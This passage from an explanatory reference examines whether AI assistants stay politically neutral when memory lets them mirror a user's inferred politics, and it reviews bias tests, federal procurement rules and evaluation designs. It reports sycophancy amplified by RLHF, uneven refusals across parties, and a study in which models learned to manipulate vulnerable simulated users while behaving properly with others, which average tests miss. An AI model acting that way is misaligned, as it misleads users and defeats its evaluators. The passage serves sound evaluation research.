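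Another standard is equal treatment of mirrored requests. If Ben wants a speech in favour of the tariffs and Anna wants one against them, both should get a good speech, not three polished paragraphs for one and a few bullet points for the other. The question they actually asked has no mirrored version, so a tester would have to turn it into a pair, such as "Why should we keep the tariffs?" and "Why should we scrap them?"

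An assistant could also set out every reasonable view: keep the tariffs, scrap them, keep only those on China, or replace them with subsidies for factories. Poole-Dayan and colleagues measure this coverage with the OvertonScore, named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society considers acceptable. The score is the share of distinct views that an answer represents, as judged by the people who hold them. An answer that represented three of those four views would score 0.75. Fisher and colleagues point out that people disagree about which views are reasonable, that long lists tire readers, and that giving every view equal prominence can make a weak position look as credible as a strong one.

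Equal approval, the standard behind the Berkeley rating study, would probably favour an answer with a short case for each side.

Finally, the assistant could refuse to discuss the issue. This treats Ben and Anna alike only if it refuses them both. In Timoneda's audit, Claude did not refuse conservatives and liberals alike when they asked about abortion. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, critics claimed that the rule similarly led networks to avoid such issues altogether.

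Whether the small changes that memory makes count as neutral depends on the standard. Suppose Ben's answer starts with the factories, and Anna's gives the same facts but starts with the farmers. Both answers may cover the same views, and neither is a refusal, so the assistant has clearly broken only the rule that everyone should get the same answer.

### Why nobody can be fully neutral

Jillian Fisher, who also led the experiment on chatbots with a hidden partisan bias, argues with her colleagues that complete neutrality is impossible even in theory. The idea of neutrality itself favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility. Moderate views aren't neutral either, because they are also a political position. Silence helps whichever side is stronger, so an assistant that won't discuss tariffs already in force slightly helps their supporters.

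A neutral system would also be hard to recognize. Neutrality could mean having neutral consequences, which nobody can fully foresee, or neutral intentions, which nobody can observe. Language models also pose technical problems, because they learn from text and feedback produced by people with political views and their answers vary at random. A model could be neutral on average and still sometimes give Ben a slanted answer.

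These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but some systems can still be more neutral than others. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose eight approximations, four of which apply to single answers. An assistant can refuse, present all reasonable views, take a side but label the answer as biased, or avoid the question by giving related information, such as "A tariff is a tax on imports." Avoidance carries risks too, since stating only the current tariff rate might sound like endorsing it.

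Three more approximations apply to a whole system: uniform neutrality, openness about the system's leanings, and "reflective neutrality". Openness could include a "political nutrition label" that breaks the leanings down by type and source. In reflective neutrality, the system reflects each user's own bias. The name comes from therapists who repeat a patient's thoughts back to stay neutral. The eighth approximation applies to the whole market, where people could compare many assistants with different biases or choose one that suits them.

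Reflective neutrality is what this reference calls mirroring. An assistant that leans towards Ben's views with Ben and Anna's with Anna is therefore approximately neutral under one item on the list but violates another. Fisher and colleagues rate each approach on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, meaning the user's control over what they see. They credit uniform neutrality with all of these except user agency, and reflective neutrality with all except safety and fairness.

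The credit for clarity and agency seems to assume that the user knows what the system is doing. If Ben doesn't know that his assistant reflects his politics, he has little control over it, and its answer is less clear to him than a standard one would be.

### Who should set an assistant's values

OpenAI argued in 2023 that users should be able to set an assistant's values, within limits defined by society. Otherwise a company has to choose one set of values for everybody. Some researchers on "pluralistic alignment", the effort to make AI serve people with conflicting values, also argue that a good system should be steerable toward many outlooks. A libertarian and a socialist could then each have an assistant that reasons from their own principles. But OpenAI also warned in 2023 that extreme customization could produce sycophantic AI that amplifies what people already believe.

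In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Jonathan Stray (2025), who later led the Berkeley study, takes the other side. He accepts that companies may build assistants with openly political views, but thinks society can do better than "directing citizens into congenial filter bubbles". No designer can work out the right stance on every dispute in advance. As an example, he cites research by Emillie de Keulenaar in which models gave different answers when asked in Armenian and in Azerbaijani which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. It seems straightforward to Stray that everyone should get the same answer, and he wants that answer to show equal respect to the people on each side, even if their arguments are not equally good.

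He compares this to the work of a mediator who favours all parties equally, because favouring one would destroy the fairness the process depends on. The comparison suggests another reason for neutrality, since opponents need some sources they both trust. A mediator who privately told each party he was on their side might satisfy both, but only until they learned what he had told the other.

Openly partisan sources don't create this problem, because their readers know which side they support. In 1870, almost 90% of American urban daily newspapers that covered politics advertised their connection to a party, according to historical research that Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*.

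Ben is a hard case for both arguments because he only wanted help with some invitations and never asked for answers with a political leaning. The argument for customization depends on choice, so it works well for Taylor, the liberal Democrat who asked Claude for progressive voting advice. A defender of mirroring could reply that Ben can turn memory off, but he would first have to suspect that it affects his political answers. The defender could also say that Ben would have chosen the leaning answer anyway. That is a guess, which OpenAI could check by asking him, and the two large rating studies have conflicting results.

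Stray's argument protects Ben better, but it still allows some differences between his answer and Anna's. Stray makes an exception for fringe beliefs. Most people who ask about the shape of the earth don't need the case for a flat one, but he thinks a flat-earther should get it, because leaving it out would be disrespectful and the arguments for a round earth should be more convincing. By similar reasoning, Ben's answer could include more about machine shops as long as Anna would still consider it fair.

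Ben and Anna no longer have the same text to argue from, but that matters less as long as memory's effect stays as small as the Princeton audit found.

### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral version is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version refers to an invasion and includes a question about why the military isn't making the border safer, while the charged liberal version includes the phrase "racist border militarization".

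GPT-5 thinking graded each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five kinds of bias. An answer loses marks if it

- dismisses the user's viewpoint,
- amplifies the political stance in the prompt,
- presents political opinions as the model's own,
- covers one side more than another when the user hasn't asked for that, or
- refuses without a valid reason.

Amplifying the user's stance is the closest of these to mirroring. OpenAI allows ChatGPT to match a user's tone, but says the reasoning, coverage and facts should stay the same however the user slants the question.

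Among the older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. The models showed more bias in response to charged liberal prompts than to charged conservative ones. The reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero, so a low score may reflect the rubric's strictness as much as a real slant.

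OpenAI also graded a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations, in which 5.75% of those on Claude's consumer app in the United States touched on politics, policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. If ChatGPT's responses divide up in the same way, OpenAI's estimate would mean that fewer than about 0.17% of political responses show signs of bias. If every biased response were about elections or voting, the upper limit would be about 2% of responses on those subjects. Both figures are low, but much higher than 0.01%.

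OpenAI's test prompts vary the user's wording, but the company doesn't describe testing the model with a memory of the user. OpenAI also left out behaviour tied to web search. The Princeton audit found that memory had its largest effect on questions about news, which often require a search, so OpenAI's test may have excluded the answers where mirroring is easiest to find.

### Anthropic's test

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair approach a topic from opposite sides, and the tasks range from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in a pair were similarly deep, engaged and well supported. It also recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often the tested model refused.

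The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The comparison was not quite equal, because some models ran with their company's standing instructions and others ran without them.

A high score for even-handedness doesn't mean that each answer is balanced. Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its answers. Leaving them out is reasonable when someone asks for a persuasive essay, but an assistant that argued every user's case with equal skill could get a perfect score.

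Scores have since risen close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without standing instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. It attributes the gain mainly to more even handling of requests for humorous or persuasive texts. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 called that model slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

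*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic gave all three of its 5.5 models 99% for even-handedness in October. The site couldn't find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result. It ran 36 pairs through two of the models, and judges from outside Anthropic rated 34 to 36 of them even-handed. Thirty-six pairs are too few to distinguish 99% from 90%. The site's repeated trials were more informative. GPT-6 Luna declined to write the Republican version of an email to a neighbour in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in 1 of 10, a difference that a single attempt at each could easily miss.

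Hall objects to companies grading themselves. He argues that a model may fail to detect a bias it shares, and that the public is unlikely to trust a grade that a company gives its own product. Anthropic did check its grader against others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But Hall's study found that models' judgments can match each other and still differ from the public's.

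The two graders also disagreed most about Llama 4, the model with the worst score. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama 4's score of 66% therefore depends partly on whether such an answer counts as unequal treatment.

Anthropic ran its recent tests both without standing instructions and with those of its consumer app, to show what consumers will encounter. But it doesn't describe any tests in which Claude remembered the user or the user stated an identity, and its 2025 test covered only single answers to short prompts. Its standards also don't bind developers using Claude through the API, who may configure it to reflect their own values.

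### Meta's figures

Meta published much less. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said the model refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. It also said Llama 4 gave strongly slanted answers about as often as Grok and half as often as Llama 3.3. The announcement didn't include the questions or the scoring rules, and it didn't mention any test in which the model was given information about the user.

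Anthropic later measured Llama 4's refusals at 9%. The two companies used different prompts, and a model that readily answers questions about abortion might still refuse to write a joke or a polemic about it. A company can therefore report a considerably lower refusal rate just by choosing which tasks to test.

### The federal rules

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government. It allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

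Fortune (2025) reported that companies across the industry were struggling with the new procurement rules and that complaints of bias had become a business risk. Hall noted in late 2025 that the administration had not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending, issued guidance that December and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Contracts must include the two principles, and vendors must provide documents such as a usage policy and a model description, along with a way for users to report bad answers. The guidance relies on this paperwork rather than a standard pass-fail test.

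The rules cover what agencies buy, so they don't apply to the ChatGPT account on Ben's phone. Even if he worked for an agency, they might not help him, because the order prohibits only intentional bias and his answer could favour Republicans without anyone at OpenAI intending it. A company could also argue that Ben prompted the slant himself by mentioning the county dinner, although he could hardly see what effect that had.

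Extending such rules to consumer products would be legally difficult. Fisher and colleagues warn that the First Amendment also protects companies' speech, and that the Supreme Court has treated content moderation decisions as a form of speech. A government has more freedom to decide what it buys.

### An assistant that is neutral only to strangers

An assistant that gives balanced answers to people it knows nothing about would do well on nearly all of these tests, even if it leans towards the views of users whose politics it has inferred.

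| Test | What the tester varies | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prompts | Political slant of the question | Little bias |
| OpenAI's traffic sample | Nothing, since the grader scores real answers one at a time | Bias only in answers that look slanted on their own |
| Anthropic's pairs | Side that the request takes | Even-handed |
| Meta's figures | Topic | Few refusals and few strong leans |
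| Federal guidance | Nothing, since agencies collect documents | Acceptable |
| OvertonScore | Topic | Good coverage |
| Equal approval | Side of the person rating the answer | Neutral |

The two OpenAI results could differ because only the real conversations draw on memories of the user. The traffic sample may therefore include mirrored answers, but a grader that sees only Ben's answer can't compare it with Anna's. It will probably pass an answer that mentions both sides, even if the factories come first.

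If the model had a memory of the user, OpenAI's test could detect strong mirroring. Its score ignores the direction of bias, so a lean towards Republicans in Ben's answer and a lean towards Democrats in Anna's would both count as bias instead of cancelling out. The test might still miss a shift as small as the one in the Princeton audit, since even the reference answers score above zero.

Anthropic's test could miss even strong mirroring. Suppose Ben's account asked for the case for tariffs and Anna's asked for the case against. Each might get an excellent answer, and the grader would rightly call the pair even-handed. The mirroring would appear only if Ben's account also asked for the case against tariffs and got a weaker answer than Anna's did.

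## Evaluation designs that separate perceived from actual balance

A tester has to vary who the user is to find out whether an assistant is neutral only with users it knows nothing about, and also has to vary who reads each answer to find out whether the assistant merely seems neutral. A small model with invented numbers shows how much a test can miss if it varies only one of these, or neither.

### A worked example

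The example puts numbers on the earlier arithmetic about Anna and Ben. An answer's slant *s* is on the Princeton audit's scale, from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican), and the reader's side *x* is −1 for Anna and +1 for Ben. Each reader perceives a slant of

*s* − *hx*

where *h* is again how hostile a balanced answer seems. Suppose *h* is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration. A balanced answer then looks like −0.5 to Ben and +0.5 to Anna.

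If the assistant shifts its answers half a point toward each user, Anna and Ben each perceive the answer they receive as neutral, although the two answers are a full point apart. If they traded answers, Ben would perceive Anna's as −1, and Anna would perceive Ben's as +1.

Mirroring of 0.1 is closer to what the Princeton researchers measured. At that level, the hostility Ben and Anna perceive in their own answers falls only from 0.5 to 0.4.

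| | No mirroring | Mirroring of 0.1 | Mirroring of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the two answers | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Hostility each reader sees in their own answer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Hostility each reader sees in the other's answer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Average slant of the two answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slant without memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose readers would rate an answer's hostility at *h* without mirroring. Mirroring of *m* lowers their rating of their own answer to *h* − *m* and raises their rating of the other person's to *h* + *m*. The average of the two ratings is therefore *h*, and half the difference is *m*. People's ratings of their own answers are not enough to calculate either value, because a rating of 0.4 could come from an *h* of 0.5 with mirroring of 0.1 or from an *h* of 0.4 with no mirroring.

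In the model, *h* is the same for everyone and doesn't change. In practice, it varies between readers, and one whose *h* was 0.2 would see an answer mirrored by 0.5 as leaning 0.3 points his way. A company's reputation can also affect *h*. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that their warnings about ChatGPT's politics made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to say it was biased against their party, so a news story about a company could quickly raise *h* without any change in the answers.

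The model also assumes that readers notice a friendly slant as fully as a hostile one. The relative hostile media effect gives reason to doubt this. If Ben registers only half of any lean towards him, mirroring of 0.1 lowers the hostility he perceives to 0.45, and the assistant would have to lean a whole point towards him to remove that hostility. Trading answers would then give an estimate of 0.075 for the mirroring instead of 0.1.

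### Three quantities to measure

The directional shift is how far memory moves answers towards the user's own side. If *p* is an answer's slant with memory and *q* its slant without, then

directional shift = average of *x*(*p* − *q*)

Multiplying by *x* makes a move to the right count as positive for Ben and a move to the left count as positive for Anna, so the two don't cancel.

Memory can also change answers without favouring the user's side. The divergence above the noise floor captures changes in any direction:

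divergence = average of |*p* − *q*| − average of |*q* − *q*′|

Here *q*′ is a second answer without memory, and the bars denote absolute value. The method comes from audits of search engines. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017) describes duplicating one experimental account, with identical settings, and running the same searches on both at the same time, so any difference between their results had to be noise.

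A second answer with memory for each user also helps distinguish consistent personalization from random variation. Suppose that answers without memory always score 0, and that with memory half of all users get answers at +1 and the other half at −1, regardless of party. The directional shift is 0 and the divergence is 1. Both figures would be the same if memory instead made each answer score +1 or −1 at random. But two answers with memory to the same user would match in the first case and differ by 1 point on average in the second.

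Finally, the perception gap compares the slant *v* that a reader perceives with the slant *j* that judges assign:

perception gap = average of *x*(*j* − *v*)

With mirroring of 0.5, Ben perceives 0 where accurate judges give +0.5, so the gap is 0.5. If Ben read a balanced answer and saw it as balanced, he would also perceive 0, but the gap would be 0. A survey of users would produce the same result in both cases.

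### What each design can detect

The table applies the example to six designs, assuming that judges are accurate and that invented users get the same treatment as real ones.

| Design | Result with mirroring of 0.1 | Result with mirroring of 0.5 | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts without memory | No slant | No slant | Anything that depends on the user |
| Invented users | Answers 0.2 apart | Answers 1.0 apart | What real memories contain |
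| Own accounts, memory on and off | Shift of 0.1 | Shift of 0.5 | How the answers seem to readers |
| Users rating their own answers | Hostility of 0.4 | No hostility | How far the answers lean |
| Swap test | Hostility of 0.4 (own) and 0.6 (other's) | Hostility of 0 and 1.0 | Whether memory caused the difference |
| Last three combined | Shift, hostility and perception gap | Shift, hostility and perception gap | Other questions, products and dates |

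Paired prompts remain a good way to check whether an assistant writes equally well for both parties, but they can't detect mirroring unless the test also includes a user whose political views the assistant could mirror.

Invented users are best for finding causes because researchers can change one detail at a time, but the results depend on a good control. When Hagar compared a memory that the user was a Democrat with no memory, the leftward shift in sources was too small to be statistically significant. Compared with the placebo memory about a houseplant, the shift was significant, at 0.05 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09).

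Another control is to give the model a different person's profile. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a profile that matched the user increased inappropriate agreement, while a different person's profile made little difference, so the increase didn't come just from having a profile in the input. However, a long conversation from a different person's history still raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 percentage points, perhaps because any personal chat makes a model respond more sociably. An auditor who used a stranger's chat history as a neutral baseline would therefore underestimate the effect of memory.

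Tests in people's own accounts use real memories, but researchers can't see exactly what the product stored, so they usually can't tell which detail changed an answer.

Asking participants to rate only their own answers is cheap, but the results are easy to misread. *Tailored to you* (2026), a nonpolitical experiment with repeated sessions, found that a chatbot with memory seemed no more appropriate or competent than one without. Competence ratings rose over the sessions in every condition, so without a control group the researchers might have credited the rise to personalization.

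### The swap test

In a swap test, a person rates an answer that the assistant personalized for someone on the other political side. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run one. The closest is the Berkeley rating study, in which Stray and colleagues had people on both sides rate the same one-sided answers. The ratings show that readers react to a strong case for the other side, but reveal little about how they would react to a paragraph that the assistant had moved because of what it remembered about the user.

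In a swap test of tariff answers, Ben and Anna would send the same questions from their own accounts. Ben would then rate four answers: his own, Anna's, another Republican's, and one from his account with memory off. Each would answer a different question, so he would never see two versions of the same answer. He wouldn't know the source of any answer, and the source used for each question would be randomized across participants. He would rate each answer's slant from −3 to +3 and say separately whether it was fair. Under the model, with mirroring of 0.1, he would perceive a slant of −0.4 in his own answer, −0.6 in Anna's, −0.4 in the other Republican's, and −0.5 in the one with memory off.

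The comparison includes the other Republican's answer because Ben might dislike Anna's for reasons unrelated to politics. An answer that assumes he works night shifts at a hospital will seem odd to him whichever way it leans. If he marks down both answers equally, the politics of Anna's answer are probably not the reason. *UXBench Pro* (2026), a test of personalized conversation, found that the apparent value of personalization depended strongly on whether the evaluator knew the user. It also varied by type of user, with critical users preferring the personalized response 61% of the time and users who said little preferring it only 38% to 40% of the time.

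Partners would need to live in the same state. Otherwise, Ben would be rating an answer about Senate candidates he can't vote for. For questions about voting advice, they would also need to share a priority, such as the cost of living.

The last step is to collect answers from both accounts with memory off, because Ben's and Anna's answers could differ due to their names or locations, which ChatGPT can still see. If Ben finds Anna's answer just as hostile without her memory, memory isn't the cause. Comparing the judges' scores with and without memory also shows whether Ben's answer moved right, Anna's moved left, or both. Swapped ratings can't show this, because readers would report the same one-point distance between answers at +0.5 and −0.5 as between answers at 0 and −1.

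### How many people a test needs

A shift of 0.1 standard deviations is hard to detect by comparing two separate groups, for example people with memory on and people with memory off. For the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people, where *d* is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. With *d* = 0.1, that is about 1,570 people per group, or 3,140 in total.

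The study needs far fewer people if each one contributes a score under both conditions. Much of the variation between people is unrelated to memory. For example, some ask about topics where the assistant's answers lean left anyway, and some would call any answer biased. Comparing each person's two scores removes these differences. If the two scores have a correlation of *r*, the total number of people needed is about 1,570 × (1 − *r*), which is 785 for a correlation of 0.5 and 314 for a correlation of 0.8.

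Collecting repeated answers further reduces the number of participants needed. Suppose each participant sends each of ten questions twice with memory and twice without, and that answers to the same question under the same settings have a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the 20 answers per setting reduces the variance of a person's measured shift to 0.1. If the true shift also differs between people, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the total variance is 0.14, and about 110 participants are enough. This explains how an audit of 160 people could detect such a small effect. Adding more questions cannot lower the requirement below about 31 participants, because the differences between people would remain. Ten questions also provide little evidence about how the assistant would answer the hundreds left untested.

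People can't rate 40 answers without the earlier ones affecting their later ratings, so the perception part of the test needs more participants than the part that uses AI judges. Readers' ratings may also vary more than the judges' scores. If their standard deviation is twice as large, the same shift is only 0.05 standard deviations, and separate groups would need about 6,280 people each. The swap test partly offsets this increase because the difference between a reader's own answer and the other side's is 2*m*, twice the effect of memory on either answer. Doubling an effect cuts the required sample to a quarter.

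### Telling slant from useful detail

A test that counts every difference as slant would penalize answers that make good use of what the assistant knows about Ben's shop. *From Preference Data to Personalization* dealt with a similar problem, since agreeing with a user is fine when the user is right. The researchers labelled the claim in each of 3,298 test messages in advance, using categories such as false, contested or a matter of experience that outsiders couldn't check, and counted agreement as a failure only where the user needed correction.

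Political evaluators could apply the idea by asking people from both parties which facts about a user should affect the answers to which questions, before anyone sees those answers. They might agree that owning a factory is relevant to tariffs and that helping at a party dinner isn't. Evaluators could then test the assistant with an invented copy of Ben who owns the same shop but helps with Democratic events. If both Bens get the paragraph on manufacturers first, the assistant is adapting to the shop.

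Evaluations should use separate raters for usefulness and slant, or at least separate questions. Knowing about the shop helps a rater judge whether the extra detail is useful to Ben, but it may also make a slanted answer seem reasonable. Raters who don't know about it can judge slant more strictly, though they may mistake relevant detail for bias.

Response length is another possible confounder. In *UXBench Pro*, the more an assistant shortened its responses after receiving a profile, the less evaluators preferred them, with a correlation of 0.96 across assistants. Memory barely shortened ChatGPT's answers in the Princeton audit, but an evaluator should still record length, because readers who find an answer too short may also rate it as less fair.

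### Checking the judges

AI judges can agree closely and still misplace the midpoint. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges that had scored at different points on the political spectrum in its early results, and tested them on a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning one and a balanced one. On a scale where positive numbers mean left, the average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5. The judges hardly differed on the balanced answer, yet its average score was almost a third of the way from zero to the left-leaning answer's.

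An error like this doesn't affect the directional shift, but it cancels out of the average perception gap only if the test includes equal numbers of participants from both parties. If the judges score everything 0.2 points too far left, the gap in the worked example shrinks to 0.3 for Ben and grows to 0.7 for Anna, and the average stays at 0.5. With the same error, a study with mostly Democratic participants would overstate the gap.

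It also matters who checks an AI judge. *From Preference Data to Personalization* reports that its AI grader matched the majority view of three of its authors on 92% of 299 examples. That may be good enough for judging whether a response challenged a false claim, but three colleagues could easily miss the same political slant. A panel checking for slant should therefore have equal numbers from each party, and the average of the two parties' ratings is a reasonable target for the judge.

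A judge that passes a check with obviously partisan answers may still miss a difference of a tenth of a point. Evaluators could test this by making small changes of known direction, such as moving the paragraph on factories from the end of an answer to the beginning, and checking whether the scores change. If they don't, a finding of no mirroring is very weak evidence that there is none.

### Privacy and changing products

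People are least willing to share the most revealing answers. In the audit by the Center for Information Technology Policy, participants could hide any part of an answer, and the researchers also ran software to remove sensitive information. A swap test is more intrusive, because a stranger from the other party, possibly from the same county, will read the text. Removing "since your shop imports steel" protects Ben, but it also removes part of the personalization. With Ben's consent, researchers could at least have the judges score both the full and edited answers to see how much slant the editing removed. The results would still leave out participants who refuse to share their answers, and they may be the people the assistant has the most information about.

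Commercial products also change without notice, as Timoneda found with Grok. Hagar's software, TRACE, records the model a researcher requested and the model the provider says it supplied. It can also run the conditions in random order so that an update doesn't affect only one of them. A tester using ordinary accounts can't keep the model version constant, but can send questions with and without memory at nearly the same time and repeat the whole test after a major release.

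Testing an assistant can change the information it has about a user. If researchers ask twenty political questions in an account with memory on, those questions may become part of the user's history, and later answers may then reflect the researchers' interest in politics. Randomizing the order of questions spreads this effect across topics. It also helps to ask the assistant to guess the user's ideology only after the political questions, as Timoneda did. An audit of real accounts could do the same to learn which users' politics the assistant had correctly inferred.

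### Training on users' own ratings

Companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of answers, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the worked example, training a model on users' ratings of how neutral each political answer is would teach it to mirror. Ben sees hostility of *h* − *m* in his own answer, which is smallest when *m* equals *h*. A model that learned to minimize this hostility would lean half a point towards every user and get perfect ratings for neutrality.

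Even a small advantage in ratings can make a behaviour more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that optimizing for a reward has this effect when the answers that show the behaviour receive more reward. An idealized form of RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by *e* to the power *βr*, where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is how strongly training optimizes for reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

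Suppose that half of an assistant's possible answers to Ben are balanced and half lean 0.1 points his way. If the reward is minus the hostility he perceives, the balanced answers earn −0.5 and the leaning ones −0.4. This small difference in Ben's ratings raises the share of leaning answers from 50% to 73% with *β* = 10, and to 95% with *β* = 30.

The theorem covers any measurable behaviour, although Shapira and colleagues mainly apply it to agreement with false beliefs. In their experiments, rewards that favoured such agreement were common and changed the models' behaviour in every setup. The incentive is weaker if the model almost never gives politically leaning answers to begin with, because training then has little to amplify.

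It is less certain whether real ratings reward leaning towards the user's views. *From Preference Data to Personalization* compared the answers that people preferred with those they rejected in three collections of human feedback. In two of them, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one about 9 to 11 percentage points more often than the rejected answer was. In the third, the margin was 1.5 points. Most often the two answers were equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement concerned claims where agreement was appropriate. On political fairness, the Berkeley study found almost no difference between ratings of balanced and one-sided answers. The push towards mirroring may therefore be slight, but strong optimization amplifies even a slight push if its direction is consistent.

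Satisfaction ratings may have a stronger effect. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, users preferred the ordinary model to the version that judged claims on their merits, even though the ordinary model ended up with the right answer under pressure only 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the other version. A company that trained on user satisfaction would have moved away from the more reliable version.

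Equal numbers of raters from each party don't solve the problem if the model can infer a rater's party. Törnberg and colleagues trained models on balanced feedback labelled by party, and one still learned to answer the parties differently. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found a more serious problem with simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A test that reported only average behaviour could easily miss this.

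If AI judges replace users, the scoring instructions may bring back the incentive to agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes a rubric for "social harmony" that rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Another model had written the rubric, and the request it was given didn't mention agreement. The researchers trained a small model on rubrics for 20 such values and for their opposites. All 20 values produced more inappropriate agreement than their opposites, by 3 percentage points on average. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, while randomly chosen values sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it. Still, scoring answers by whether a particular user would find them fair is an obvious way to train mirroring by accident.

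A safer reward would come from people on both sides rating the same answer, regardless of which user it was written for. If Ben's answer leans 0.5 points his way, Republicans see no hostility in it and Democrats see 1 point. Each side sees 0.5 points in a balanced answer. Both answers therefore average 0.5, so a company that used a simple average would give the model no reason to prefer balance. Squaring the ratings before averaging them favours balance, with a penalty of 0.5 for the leaning answer and 0.25 for the balanced one. Counting only the less satisfied side's rating also favours balance, with penalties of 1 and 0.5. Alternatively, a company could subtract a penalty for the directional shift from the reward, as Shapira and colleagues propose doing for agreement.

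### Equal approval of unequal answers

The Berkeley study's standard, maximum equal approval, has the same weakness if each side rates a different answer. Suppose an assistant gives Ben the conservative case and Anna the liberal one. Based on the Berkeley averages, approval would be 0.74 on Ben's side and 0.75 on Anna's, compared with 0.68 and 0.69 for the balanced answer. The gap between the sides is 0.01 in both cases, but both sides approve more of the one-sided answers, so a careless evaluator would judge those answers more neutral than the balanced one.

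The definition rules this out because it compares the two sides' approval of one answer to one question. Stray and colleagues rejected an existing dataset, PRISM, partly because its participants had each written their own prompts, so there were no shared answers for opposing groups to approve or reject. A company's satisfaction scores have the same flaw, since each user rates only what the assistant wrote for them. If Anna's side had also rated Ben's answer, its approval would have been 0.48, and the gap would have been 0.26 instead of 0.01.
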